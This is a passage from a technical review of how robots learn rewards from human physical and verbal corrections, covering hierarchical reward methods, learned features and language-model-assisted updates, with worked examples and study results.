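Because both levels share w, the software can learn from both kinds of advice at once. Each piece of advice becomes a rule that the chosen footstep position should score at least as well as every other position within reach, or that the chosen path should score at least as well as every other path. The software looks for small weights that satisfy these rules as nearly as possible, allowing for some mistakes by the expert.

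A table could have levels of the same kind, with large regions for planning the route and exact positions for moving the arm. Suppose one region contains four positions, two over the laptop with a reward of −1 each and two clear of it with a reward of 0. The region's average reward is −0.5, which is too low if the arm can keep to the clear positions and too high if it might slip. Kolter and colleagues mention the maximum (here 0) and the minimum (−1) as alternatives to the average.

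Shared weights suit tasks where the larger choice matters only because of the smaller movements it leads to. They don't suit choosing a drink, because carrying water may involve exactly the same movements as carrying coffee, in which case no weight on height, tilt or distance can express a preference for water.

### Finding subtasks in demonstrations

Kolter and colleagues assume that an engineer has already defined the levels. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, find subtasks automatically, on the assumption that a new subtask usually begins where the motion changes character. HIRL stands for hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, and it works as follows:

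1. The software takes short windows of each demonstration and groups those with similar motion. Within a group, a linear formula predicts the next state fairly well from the current one.
2. It marks a transition wherever a demonstration passes from one group to another.
3. It looks for transitions that happen at similar places and times across the demonstrations. Each cluster of them becomes a subgoal.
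4. It records progress in a list v, with one entry for each subgoal. An entry changes from 0 to 1 only when the robot reaches that subgoal after all the earlier ones.
5. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit weights for the ordinary features f and for the progress list:

R(s, a) = θ_f · f(s, a) + θ_s · v

Subgoals let the reward depend on the order in which the robot does things. For the mug, the subgoals might be grasping it, passing the laptop and reaching the table. If each is worth 1, the progress part of the reward is 3 when the robot completes them in order. If the robot reaches the table without ever grasping the mug, the progress part is 0, even though the arm is in the same place.

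Krishnan and colleagues tested the method mainly in simulation, on tasks such as parking a car between two others. From five demonstrations, the software found two intermediate subgoals, which corresponded to getting the car into position and turning it correctly before reversing. The car then practised with the learned reward. The table compares its success rate with that of a car using a reward from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

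| Parking task | With subgoals | Without subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Car knows its speed, after 1,250 attempts | 93% | 60% |
| Car does not know its speed, after 2,000 attempts | 86% | Under 10% |

A record of its progress helps the car most when it can't observe its speed. Pulling forward and backing in pass through similar positions, so without that record the car can't determine which of the two it should be doing. When the car could observe its speed, the rewards with and without subgoals eventually led to nearly the same best score during training (0.965 and 0.950, respectively), so the subgoals mainly reduced the amount of practice needed.

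Subgoals can also slow learning. Krishnan and colleagues built a maze with only one route through it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could already recover that route from the demonstrations, and adding subgoals made learning 60% slower.

Two features of the method limit its use with corrections. It finds a subgoal only where several demonstrations change in a similar way, so it can't find one from a single push past a laptop. The weights θ_f in the formula above also stay the same throughout the task. The reward therefore can't penalise height while the robot carries a full mug and ignore it on the way back with an empty gripper, unless an engineer adds a feature that combines height with carrying a mug.

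### One reward for what to do and another for how

Qian and colleagues remove the second limit by writing separate rewards for the two levels:

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = r_opt(s, o) + p_H(o⁻, s, o)

r_L(s, o, a) = r_p(s, o, a) + p_L(s, o, a)

The high-level reward r_H scores the choice of option o in state s after the previous option o⁻. Its first term is the task reward the robot expects to collect before the option ends. The low-level reward r_L scores an action a taken during option o, and its first term measures progress on the subtask. The two terms marked p contain the person's preferences about which subtask comes next and how the robot should carry it out.

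Suppose a robot is laying out two plates and two glasses of water, and the person wants both plates on the table first. Once the robot has put down one plate, another plate and a glass are each worth 1 to the task, but p_H adds 0.5 for a second item of the same kind. The plate scores 1.5 and the glass 1, so the robot fetches the plate. Later, p_L subtracts 1 for every step the robot takes over a laptop while carrying a glass, but nothing while it carries a plate.

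Qian and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward r(s, a) cannot express some preferences of this kind, but the result depends on what the state contains. If an engineer added the current and previous subtasks to the state, an ordinary reward could express these preferences too, much as HIRL handles order with its progress list. Even so, separate rewards may be easier to write. An engineer can check whether the current option is "chop an onion" in one line of code, but would need many lines to work it out from the coordinates of the knife and the vegetables.

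The researchers tested this by having a language model, GPT-4o, turn written instructions into code for the preference terms. Their software discarded code that did not run, trained policies for the subtasks, and kept the policies that still completed their subtasks. It then trained policies for choosing among subtasks. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote single rewards from the same instructions. The percentages below are the shares of policies that reached the highest possible score for completing the task and following the instructions. For the rewards that GPT-4o wrote, they include only policies that completed the task.

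| Simulated task | Instructions | Two-level reward | Single reward | No preference terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type of supply before starting another; avoid hazards while carrying supplies | 69% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between them; keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Making a salad | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 93% | 10% | 0% |

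The single rewards failed in different ways. In the task with the stool, the single reward penalised the robot for being near the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down an egg, so the robot did not avoid the stool on the way. In the rescue task, some single rewards used the robot's current location as a guess at the last delivery. In the salad task, by contrast, a single reward could have expressed the chopping order, but only one of GPT-4o's attempts did.

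Thirty people recruited online then watched videos of the rescue and salad robots and rated from 1 to 5 how well each robot followed the instructions. The average rating for finishing one type of supply first was 4.76 with the two-level reward and 2.42 with the single reward. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding hazards were similar with both rewards. The researchers wrote the instructions, so the scores do not show whether the robots did what the raters themselves would have liked.

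For the two-level reward, the researchers also told GPT-4o which instructions were about choosing a subtask and which were about how to carry it out. A person who pushes a robot's arm doesn't provide that label. Qian and colleagues mention combining their method with users' corrections as future work.

### Learning both levels from rankings

With enough attempts, a robot can learn at both levels from unlabelled feedback. In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues trained simulated robots in which a higher-level policy chose an option, such as a type of grasp, and a lower-level policy set the details of the movement. After an attempt, the software could request a preference between the last two results.

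The method learns two kinds of reward model. One predicts how much a person would like a result, described by a few features such as how far a grasp displaced the object. The other predicts the same reward before the robot moves, based on the situation and the planned movement. Each option, such as a pinch grasp, has its own version of this second model. If every pinch grasp ranks badly, the robot learns to choose another type of grasp, but if only some do, it learns to pinch better. The robot therefore needs rankings of many attempts to tell whether the fault is at the level of choosing a grasp or performing it.

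In one task, a simulated arm learned to throw a ball at a target from the left or the right. After 500 throws, it chose the better side 97% of the time, compared with 75% without the separate model of how much a person would like each result. In the other task, a simulated hand learned three types of grasp, and its success rate rose from 58% to 89% over 250 attempts. It got worse at choosing the grasp type at first, because the new reward models had little data, but then recovered.

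The software can also ask only when it expects an answer to be informative. Over 200 throws, it asked about 60 questions with a lenient threshold and about 10 with a stricter one, and performance fell only moderately.

The answers came from a known reward with added noise, not from people. Hundreds of attempts would be far too many for someone waiting for a drink. Corrections could be more efficient than rankings, because their direction and timing may provide extra clues about which level is at fault.

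### Assigning a correction to a level

Bayes' rule offers a way to use those clues. The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. A robot reaches for a glass, and the person pulls its arm back. They may want a different object, or they may dislike the path because the arm could knock something over. The two explanations start out equally likely. Someone who wants a different object pulls the arm straight back with probability 0.6. Someone who dislikes the path does so with probability 0.2, because they are more likely to push the arm sideways. The probability of "wrong object" is then

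(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The robot's conclusion depends on the starting probabilities as well as the pull. If the robot has picked the wrong object in only one of every ten past corrected reaches, "wrong object" starts at 0.1 and the same pull raises it only to 0.25. A robot that rarely picks the wrong object should therefore interpret the pull differently from one that often does.

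A third explanation makes the inference harder. The person may want the glass, but only after someone has wiped the table. They would then pull the arm straight back as often as they would if the robot had reached for the wrong object.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of a pull straight back | Probability after the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Wrong time | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
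| Wrong path | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The pull makes a problem with the path less likely, but the robot would need other evidence, such as a comment from the person or the state of the table, to distinguish between the other two explanations.

The robot could also test its conclusion. In the earlier case with two explanations, suppose it reaches for the same glass by a different path. The person intervenes again with probability 0.9 if the object is wrong, and with probability 0.1 if only the first path was wrong. A second intervention raises the probability of "wrong object" from 0.75 to 0.96. If the person lets the robot continue, that probability falls to 0.25. The drawback is that three times out of four, the robot will be reaching again for something the person does not want.

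The software could then change only the preference at the more likely level, or divide the change between the levels in proportion to their probabilities. This resembles the choice between learning features one at a time and all at once. If a full correction would change a preference by 0.4, and the probabilities are 0.75 for objects and 0.25 for paths, dividing it changes the preference about objects by 0.3 and the preference about paths by 0.1. Choosing one level will sometimes put the whole change at the wrong level, while dividing it almost always puts a small part there.

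A more complete method would not assign the correction to one level at all. It would keep a probability for every combination of high-level preferences θ_H and low-level preferences θ_L, and update them together:

P(θ_H, θ_L | correction) ∝ P(correction | θ_H, θ_L) × P(θ_H, θ_L)

The probability of "wrong object" is then the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which the person wants a different object. This works only if the software's list of possible corrections includes some that end in a different place, unlike the bent paths in the method of Bajcsy and colleagues.

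### Systems that respond at more than one level

The closest published systems use language. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that has to put scissors in a closed drawer. When it reaches for the scissors, the person tells it to open the drawer first. The language model GPT-4 classifies this as a correction to the plan, so the system makes a new plan. The gripper then misses the drawer handle, and the person tells it to move a little to the right. GPT-4 classifies this as a correction to the movement and rewrites the code for opening the drawer.

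Afterwards, GPT-4 extracts knowledge that might be useful again. From corrections to plans, it saves constraints and preferences, such as that the robot can hold only one thing at a time or that the user prefers milk to cola. From corrections to movements, it saves settings such as the position of the gripper or how far to pull a drawer. For a new task, the system looks for saved knowledge from tasks with similar descriptions and similar-looking objects.

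On a real arm, the system needed less than half as many movement corrections in the first round as an earlier system that treated every correction as a new instruction. Three of the researchers gave the corrections. Zha and colleagues also corrected the robot's plans in one set of tasks and then tested it on related ones. The related tasks needed an average of 0 to 0.67 further corrections, depending on the type of knowledge involved, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that only reused saved plans.

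These results suggest that sorting corrections by level is feasible when people explain their corrections. But Zha and colleagues measured how many corrections the robot needed and did not count how often GPT-4 chose the wrong level. The system also chooses one level without estimating how likely that choice is to be right, and it stores rules and settings instead of learning a reward.

*No, to the Right* (2023) also uses a language model, GPT-3, to separate small adjustments such as "tilt down a little bit" from instructions that make sense only in the context of the whole scene. It uses this distinction to control the arm while a person steers it, not to infer a reward.

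Other systems have levels but do not need to work out which one a correction concerns. In *RT-H* (2024), a robot model describes its next movement in a short phrase, then turns the phrase into an action. A person can type a different phrase. The developers then retrain only the part of the model that chooses phrases, assuming the other part can already carry them out.

The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) also has a higher-level policy that gives verbal instructions to a lower-level one. The lower-level policy can follow instructions for steps of the task, such as pouring something into a bag, and for general adjustments, such as moving the left arm towards the person. Corrections such as "wrong object" and "a bit to the left" can therefore both take the form of instructions to the lower-level policy.

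Another solution is to ask the person about the levels in a fixed order. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) does this with hierarchically guided DAgger, which is different from the human-gated HG-DAgger. When an attempt fails, the expert first gives the right subtask at each point where the robot chose one. The software then goes through the attempt from the start, asking for the right actions in any subtask that the robot chose correctly but carried out badly, and stops at the first wrong choice.

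If the robot brought coffee instead of water, the expert would correct only the choice, without having to explain how to carry the coffee. Le and colleagues show that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For a task with 10 subtasks of 5 actions each, labelling every action takes 50 labels. Labelling the 10 choices and the actions in one faulty subtask takes 15, plus a quick check of whether each subtask succeeded. In a simulated maze, the method approached a 100% success rate within 1,000 attempts. It learns a policy, not a reward, and relies on an expert to answer structured questions after each failure.

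Recent work has not closed the gap. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) discusses corrections to a robot's plan separately from corrections to its movements. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) presents a robot that learns from occasional human help, but its two levels are the wheeled base and the arm. Both act at the same timescale and share a single reward for success, and the researchers say the design does not directly extend to tasks with several stages.

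Existing methods usually assume in advance which level of the task a physical correction concerns. Losey and colleagues treat a push as evidence about how the robot should do the task, whereas *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* uses a push to infer which goal the person has in mind. These assumptions suited the experiments because the researchers had decided what people would correct. At home, the same person may object to the robot's path at one meal and its choice of drink at another.

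No published system appears to combine a reward with separate levels, physical corrections from people, and probabilities for which level each correction concerns. One obstacle is that nobody has measured values such as the 0.6 and 0.2 in the example. Researchers could assign participants a particular objection, to the object, the timing or the path, and then count how often each objection leads to a pull, a sideways push or a stop. If the counts were nearly the same for all three objections, the robot could not infer the level from the correction alone and would have to ask.

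## Adding features, scene changes and words to corrections

A push usually changes several features at once, so its purpose is often unclear. Updating only the feature that changed most filters out some accidental changes, but it doesn't help if the software has no feature for what the person cares about. Researchers have tried making the software learn less from pushes that don't fit its existing features. They have also tried letting the person teach it a new feature, move the objects instead of the arm, or say what the push was for.

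### When no known feature explains a push

Suppose the software measures only how close a mug is to the table. The robot carries the mug at a tilt, and the person twists the gripper to straighten the mug but also happens to lower it. Losey and colleagues' update rule raises the weight for closeness to the table, because it has no other weight to change.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) designed software that first estimates whether its features can explain the push. Engineers usually fix β in the Boltzmann-rational formula in advance, but this software infers it from the person's behaviour. β comes out high if the behaviour is nearly the best possible under some set of weights, and low if it looks clumsy under every set. A low β suggests that a feature is missing.

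For full demonstrations, the software can calculate a probability for every combination of β and θ on a coarse grid. That would take too long during a push, so it uses a shortcut. It compares the person's push, u_H, with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, u*:

β = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints the person can push (seven on this arm) and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose λ = 1 and the person's push has a squared size of 10. Then β is 3.5 if the smallest push with the same effect has a squared size of 9, and 0.39 if it has a squared size of 1. Twisting a gripper is an inefficient way to lower a mug, so the push in the example gets a low β.

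To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. They could then see which values of β were typical when the software had the relevant feature and which were typical when it did not. For a new push, the software calculates the probability p that its known features explain the push, and scales the update accordingly:

θ ← θ + α × p × (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

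If the push moves the mug 0.4 closer to the table and α is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.18 when p is 0.9 and by 0.02 when p is 0.1.

In a user study, 12 people corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The software had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, estimating β gave lower regret than keeping it fixed (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β. They did not rate that robot as better at completing the task or at understanding them, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the tilt still carries the cup at a tilt.

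The method can assign high confidence to the wrong feature when a missing feature varies together with a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies, but the software had no feature for distance from the body. It correctly reported low confidence for paths from one starting position. From another, some paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the software treated them as strong evidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Paths from more varied starting points would reduce this error.

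Low confidence can also come from an error in the method's model of the person, which the method cannot distinguish from a missing feature. If someone pushes at an awkward angle because of a stiff shoulder, the push would look like a correction for an unknown feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss corrections it can't explain, but such a robot could ignore the people who find it hardest to push.

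### Teaching the missing feature

Instead of dismissing the push, the robot can ask for help. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, propose asking the person for feature traces. (This is FERL, one of the methods that Mehta and Losey compared with their own.) To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, they might start with the gripper directly above it and move outwards until the distance feels comfortable. The procedure has four steps:

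1. A push produces a β below a preset threshold, so the robot asks for several traces.
2. A neural network learns a feature φ, with values between 0 and 1, that falls along each trace.
3. The software adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0.
4. It returns to the original push and uses it to update the new weight.

The network learns from the order of the positions. For any two positions on the same trace, the software uses the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1 and the feature's value φ in place of the reward. Training raises the probability that the earlier position has more of the feature. Every pair of positions provides a comparison, so a short movement yields a lot of data. Traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs, so ten give 7,410. The software also treats the feature's value as roughly equal at the start of every trace,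 and likewise at the end, which puts the traces on a common scale.

Traces also cover positions that good demonstrations avoid. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug will rarely hold it over the laptop, so the demonstrations include few examples of the worst positions. From the same demonstrations, the software must also infer which features matter and how much each one counts. A trace isolates one feature, and the software uses the push to estimate how much that feature counts.

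Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real arm, with data from an expert who understood the algorithm. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the learned reward was closer to the true one than the reward a neural network learned from full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. The final reward built on these features was still more accurate than one learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert also supplied the pushes that set the weights.

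Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. In a real correction, the person has to recognise which feature is missing and think of movements that express it. That is easy for distance from a laptop but hard for something like comfort. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because the two happened to vary together in the data, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. An engineer would therefore still need to know whether the missing feature depends on the mug's position or its tilt.

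*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach the robot each feature separately before teaching it how to combine them. Merker and colleagues make diagnosis easier by having the robot name the feature it is unsure about before asking for more demonstrations.

Some evidence suggests that adding features also improves people's experience of the robot. In *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 48 participants and a robot that attempted household tasks. Adding features learned from interventions improved the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust. The experiment compared this robot with one that gained no new features, so it doesn't show which way of teaching features works best.

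### Moving the objects instead of the arm

If a cup stands next to the laptop, every trace that moves away from the laptop may also move away from the cup. More traces of the same kind won't show which object mattered. Ngui and colleagues address this with FERRET, which builds on FERL. The robot replays the same movement while the person moves the objects until the movement becomes acceptable. The arm's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the improvement.

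People do this in extended reality, where they see a virtual robot and virtual objects. They can place the arm over a laptop without risking damage, and swap an empty cup for a full one to show that the contents matter.

FERRET needs more information about the scene than FERL uses. Its simplest version, the relational model, describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. A neural network g gives each object a score, and the software combines the scores into one feature:

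φ = softplus(τ × log Σ exp(g(object) / τ))

The sum runs over the objects, and τ is 0.5. Softplus keeps the result positive, and the software then rescales it to between 0 and 1. The part inside the brackets is close to the highest single score. If the laptop scores 2 and two other objects score 0, it comes to 2.02, so harmless objects barely affect the result. Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop 20 cm to the left is equivalent to moving the gripper 20 cm to the right, so the software can learn the same feature from either kind of trace.

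Ngui and colleagues also tested two graph models, in which the network learns relations between objects on its own. The table compares these models with FERL in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Moving the arm | All the models learned the feature |
| Avoid the laptop | Moving objects | Only the relational model learned it about as well as from arm movements; the graph models marked too wide an area |
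| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Moving the arm | Every model marked the area around both objects |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Moving objects | The relational model came close to the true feature; FERL failed |
| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | Moving the arm, with open and closed cups | FERL learned the same feature for both cups; the graph models made almost no error with the closed cup |

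The second scenario is the best evidence for scene changes, because the same model failed with one kind of trace and succeeded with the other. The third scenario doesn't test scene changes, since all its traces came from moving the arm. The traces with the closed cup included examples marked "no preference". The newer models had an advantage in this scenario because their inputs, unlike FERL's, recorded whether the cup was open.

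All three scenarios concern where the arm should go, so none tests a preference that people cannot express by moving the robot, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves and entered the objects' attributes by hand. They have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether people would think to move the laptop when the robot annoys them. The method learns features but not their weights. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could show the weights by moving an object only until the robot's path becomes acceptable.

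### Adding a phrase to a push

A person can explain a push more simply by saying something at the same time. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the push and the phrase in one Bayesian update. The push shows how the movement should change, and the words help show which of the resulting changes the person intended.

One language model reads the phrase, along with a description of the scene and the feature changes that the push caused, and marks the relevant features. A second estimates how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident it is in that estimate. The software converts the confidence into a variance σ², which is small when the confidence is high. The update for each weight is

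θ ← θ + v × (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (v + σ²)

Here ΔΦ is the change in the feature that the push caused, and v sets how freely the weight can move. The value of v is large for features that the first language model marked as relevant and tiny for the rest. (This is a rearranged form of the published formula.)

In the earlier example, a person in a chair pulled the mug down and accidentally brought it closer to themselves. Closeness to the table rose by 0.4 and closeness to the person by 0.1. If the person also says "lower", the first language model marks only closeness to the table, so v is 0.5 for that feature and 0.005 for closeness to the person. The second model's output is a suggested increase of 0.5 in the table weight.

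| Confidence in the words | σ² | Change due to the push | Change due to the words | Total change in the table weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.198 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the language model has low confidence, the result is almost the same as all-at-once learning from the push alone, but when it has high confidence, its suggestion determines nearly the whole change. If it suggests no change to the weight for closeness to the person and has medium confidence, that weight rises by 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for all-at-once learning.

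In a simulation, a robot arm had to carry an object round an obstacle, and avoiding the obstacle meant moving away from the goal. The error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. A version that gave the push to the language models but did not use it directly in the update had an error of 0.043. It also came close to QuickLAP in simulated driving. These results suggest that the push was useful mainly as context for the words.

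The results changed when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car using a steering wheel and a microphone. QuickLAP's error was 0.46, significantly lower than the 0.57 for the version that updated from words alone and the 0.58 for steering alone. People often used phrases such as "move to the right lane", which did not match any single feature. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The simulated phrases had been much easier to match to features, which probably explains why the push had seemed unnecessary.

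The improvement over physical corrections was also much smaller with these participants than in the arm simulation, about 21% compared with more than half. Participants found QuickLAP easier to understand than steering alone (3.83 compared with 2.03 on a seven-point scale) and more collaborative, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Abi Nader and colleagues had shown the participants the behaviour to teach. In a smaller study, 12 expert users corrected an arm with a 3D mouse, and both versions that used language again did better than physical corrections alone.

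Recording speech, transcribing it and running the two language models also took roughly three to six seconds in total per correction, by which time the mug may already have passed the laptop. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and faster transcription could bring this below a second. QuickLAP also starts with a fixed list of features, so a phrase about tilt is no help if the software does not measure tilt.

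### Using words to decide what to ignore

A neural network that learns a reward without a list of features has the opposite problem, because it can use anything in its input. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that sees someone pick up a coffee cup and wrongly concludes that they did so because of the colour of the clutter behind it.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to tell the network what to ignore. Their robot carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then minimises

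error in explaining the demonstrations + λ × Σ (1 − m_j) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The second term penalises the network if the reward changes when each irrelevant number is randomly changed. If only the laptop matters and shifting the person's position changes the reward from 1.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.4 before multiplying by λ.

A simpler method would delete the irrelevant numbers, but then the network could not use a number that had been wrongly marked irrelevant. With a penalty, it can still use that number if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. In simulation, deletion worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks. The penalty worked with both, and the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than ordinary language-conditioned learning to reach the same accuracy.

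People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what they meant to avoid. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarification also raised the share of numbers marked relevant that really were relevant from 53% with the vague instructions to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start.

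Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. Regret was 45% lower than with ordinary language-conditioned learning when a language model supplied the marks, and 59% lower with perfect marks. The difference shows roughly how much the language model's mistakes increased regret. The researchers say the approach should extend to corrections, but they tested it only with demonstrations.

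*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses spoken corrections to edit the list of features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then set the weights. In a simple navigation test, a rival method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

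### Features that matter only in some situations

A mug near a laptop may be a problem only when it is full. Qian and colleagues handle this kind of difference by giving each subtask its own reward. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, instead calibrate each feature to the situation. They assume that a person's general preference, such as valuing safety over speed, stays the same while the situation changes how much a feature matters. The reward is still a weighted sum, but of the calibrated features. If closeness to the laptop is 0.8 and its weight is −1, the calibrated feature might stay at 0.8 for a full mug, which lowers the reward by 0.8, and drop to 0 for an empty one, which leaves the reward unchanged.

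To teach the adjustment, a person looks at two scenes and says which one better respects a single feature, or that there is no difference. One scene might show an empty mug near the laptop and the other a full one. Because the person judges only that feature rather than the whole behaviour, each answer gives specific information about it. In simulation, the method needed a tenth as many later questions about overall preferences to match the accuracy of methods that learned the effects of context indirectly. It did not always learn that a feature was irrelevant, for example when the stove was off.

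Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then asked 12 people aged 22 to 65 to teach their own preferences about how a robot should carry a utensil. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the ordinary ones, even with 25 comparisons per feature. Ratings improved with 50 comparisons and then levelled off. The study had no outside measure of what each person wanted, so it relied on their own judgement, but it did test preferences that the participants actually held.

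Those preferences varied. Six people wanted roughly the same relationship between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. For distance from a hot stove, seven people broadly agreed and the other five each wanted something different.

### Assumptions from the language model

This variation supports an objection to using language models to interpret corrections. When a person says little, the language model relies on what people usually want. Someone who corrects the robot to protect a laptop may not care about the old calculator beside it, but FLEX could extend the rule to both. The robot would then follow a preference the person may never have expressed, in situations where nobody has corrected it.

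The FLEX paper responds that language models provide reasonable assumptions about the preferences people share, which lets a robot learn from very few corrections. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also suggest that common preferences could be a useful starting point, but they conclude from their results that robots still need to learn individual ones.

Abi Nader and colleagues rely on the confidence estimates to limit the damage. The lower the language model's confidence, the more influence the push has. This works only if confidence is low when the model's suggestion is likely to be wrong. Suppose someone wants their mug near the laptop because that is the only place they can reach. They pull the arm towards the laptop, raising closeness to it by 0.4, and say "Careful". The language model might treat this as a request to protect the laptop and suggest lowering the weight for closeness by 0.5.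 With v = 0.5 as before, low confidence (σ² = 50) would still raise the weight by 0.19, as the person wanted. High confidence (σ² = 0.01) would lower it by 0.49, almost as if the person had not touched the robot. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and that calibrating language models remains an open problem.

The objection is weaker when the language model decides only which features matter. In the simulations by Hwang and colleagues, some preferences were unusual, such as keeping the mug close to the laptop. The language model only had to mark the laptop as relevant, and the demonstrations showed whether to approach or avoid it. FLEX similarly uses language to choose features and learns their weights from demonstrations.

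An example from outside assistive robotics suggests why this division of labour is sensible. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It chose the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and height) but combined them badly. Its reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although neither was wrong for the task. On a different set of tasks, a reward from a language model was the best of the three starting points the researchers tried, so how good these rewards are can vary a lot from task to task.

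Choosing the features can still introduce a wrong assumption, as with the calculator. Hwang and colleagues suggest letting people correct the language model's marks. A robot that had just extended a rule from laptops to all electronics could ask whether the rule should cover the calculator too, and the person could answer in one word.

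## Whether people correct robots as the models assume

Most methods that learn from corrections assume that a person watches the robot, steps in once its behaviour is bad enough, and then does something better. They also assume that if the person doesn't step in, the behaviour was acceptable. In the 2025 study cited in the discussion of silence, Wang, Wang and colleagues observed that researchers had built these assumptions into learning algorithms without testing them.

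### Less patience with a competent robot

Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people with an average age of 27.5 from a university community. Each person supervised the block-placing arm through 64 attempts. The researchers varied two factors, creating six groups of ten people.

The first was competence. The arm planned to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the others missed the holes. The second was movement style. Predictable movements were short and efficient, legible ones exaggerated their direction to make the goal clear early, and illegible ones started towards a hole the robot did not plan to use.

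The robot followed preset paths, though participants believed it was learning from them. Differences between the groups therefore can't come from the robot improving faster in one of them.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the less competent one and missed fewer of its failures. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the competent robot more.

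| | Robot usually succeeds | Robot usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable movement | 14% | 5% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible movement | 16% | 4% |
| Failures that people left uncorrected | 3% | 11% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 10% | 2% |

With illegible movements, competence made no clear difference to the timing. The style of movement did not significantly affect how well people judged whether a correction was needed.

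Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with an incompetent one. Workload could also explain part of the result. The less competent robot needed correcting in about 48 of the 64 attempts and the more competent one in about 16, so tiredness may have made people wait longer or let failures pass.

The timing results are also less certain than their p-values indicate, because the analysis treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. The error rates do not have this problem, but the difference in needless corrections was not quite statistically significant when the researchers left out each person's first eight attempts.

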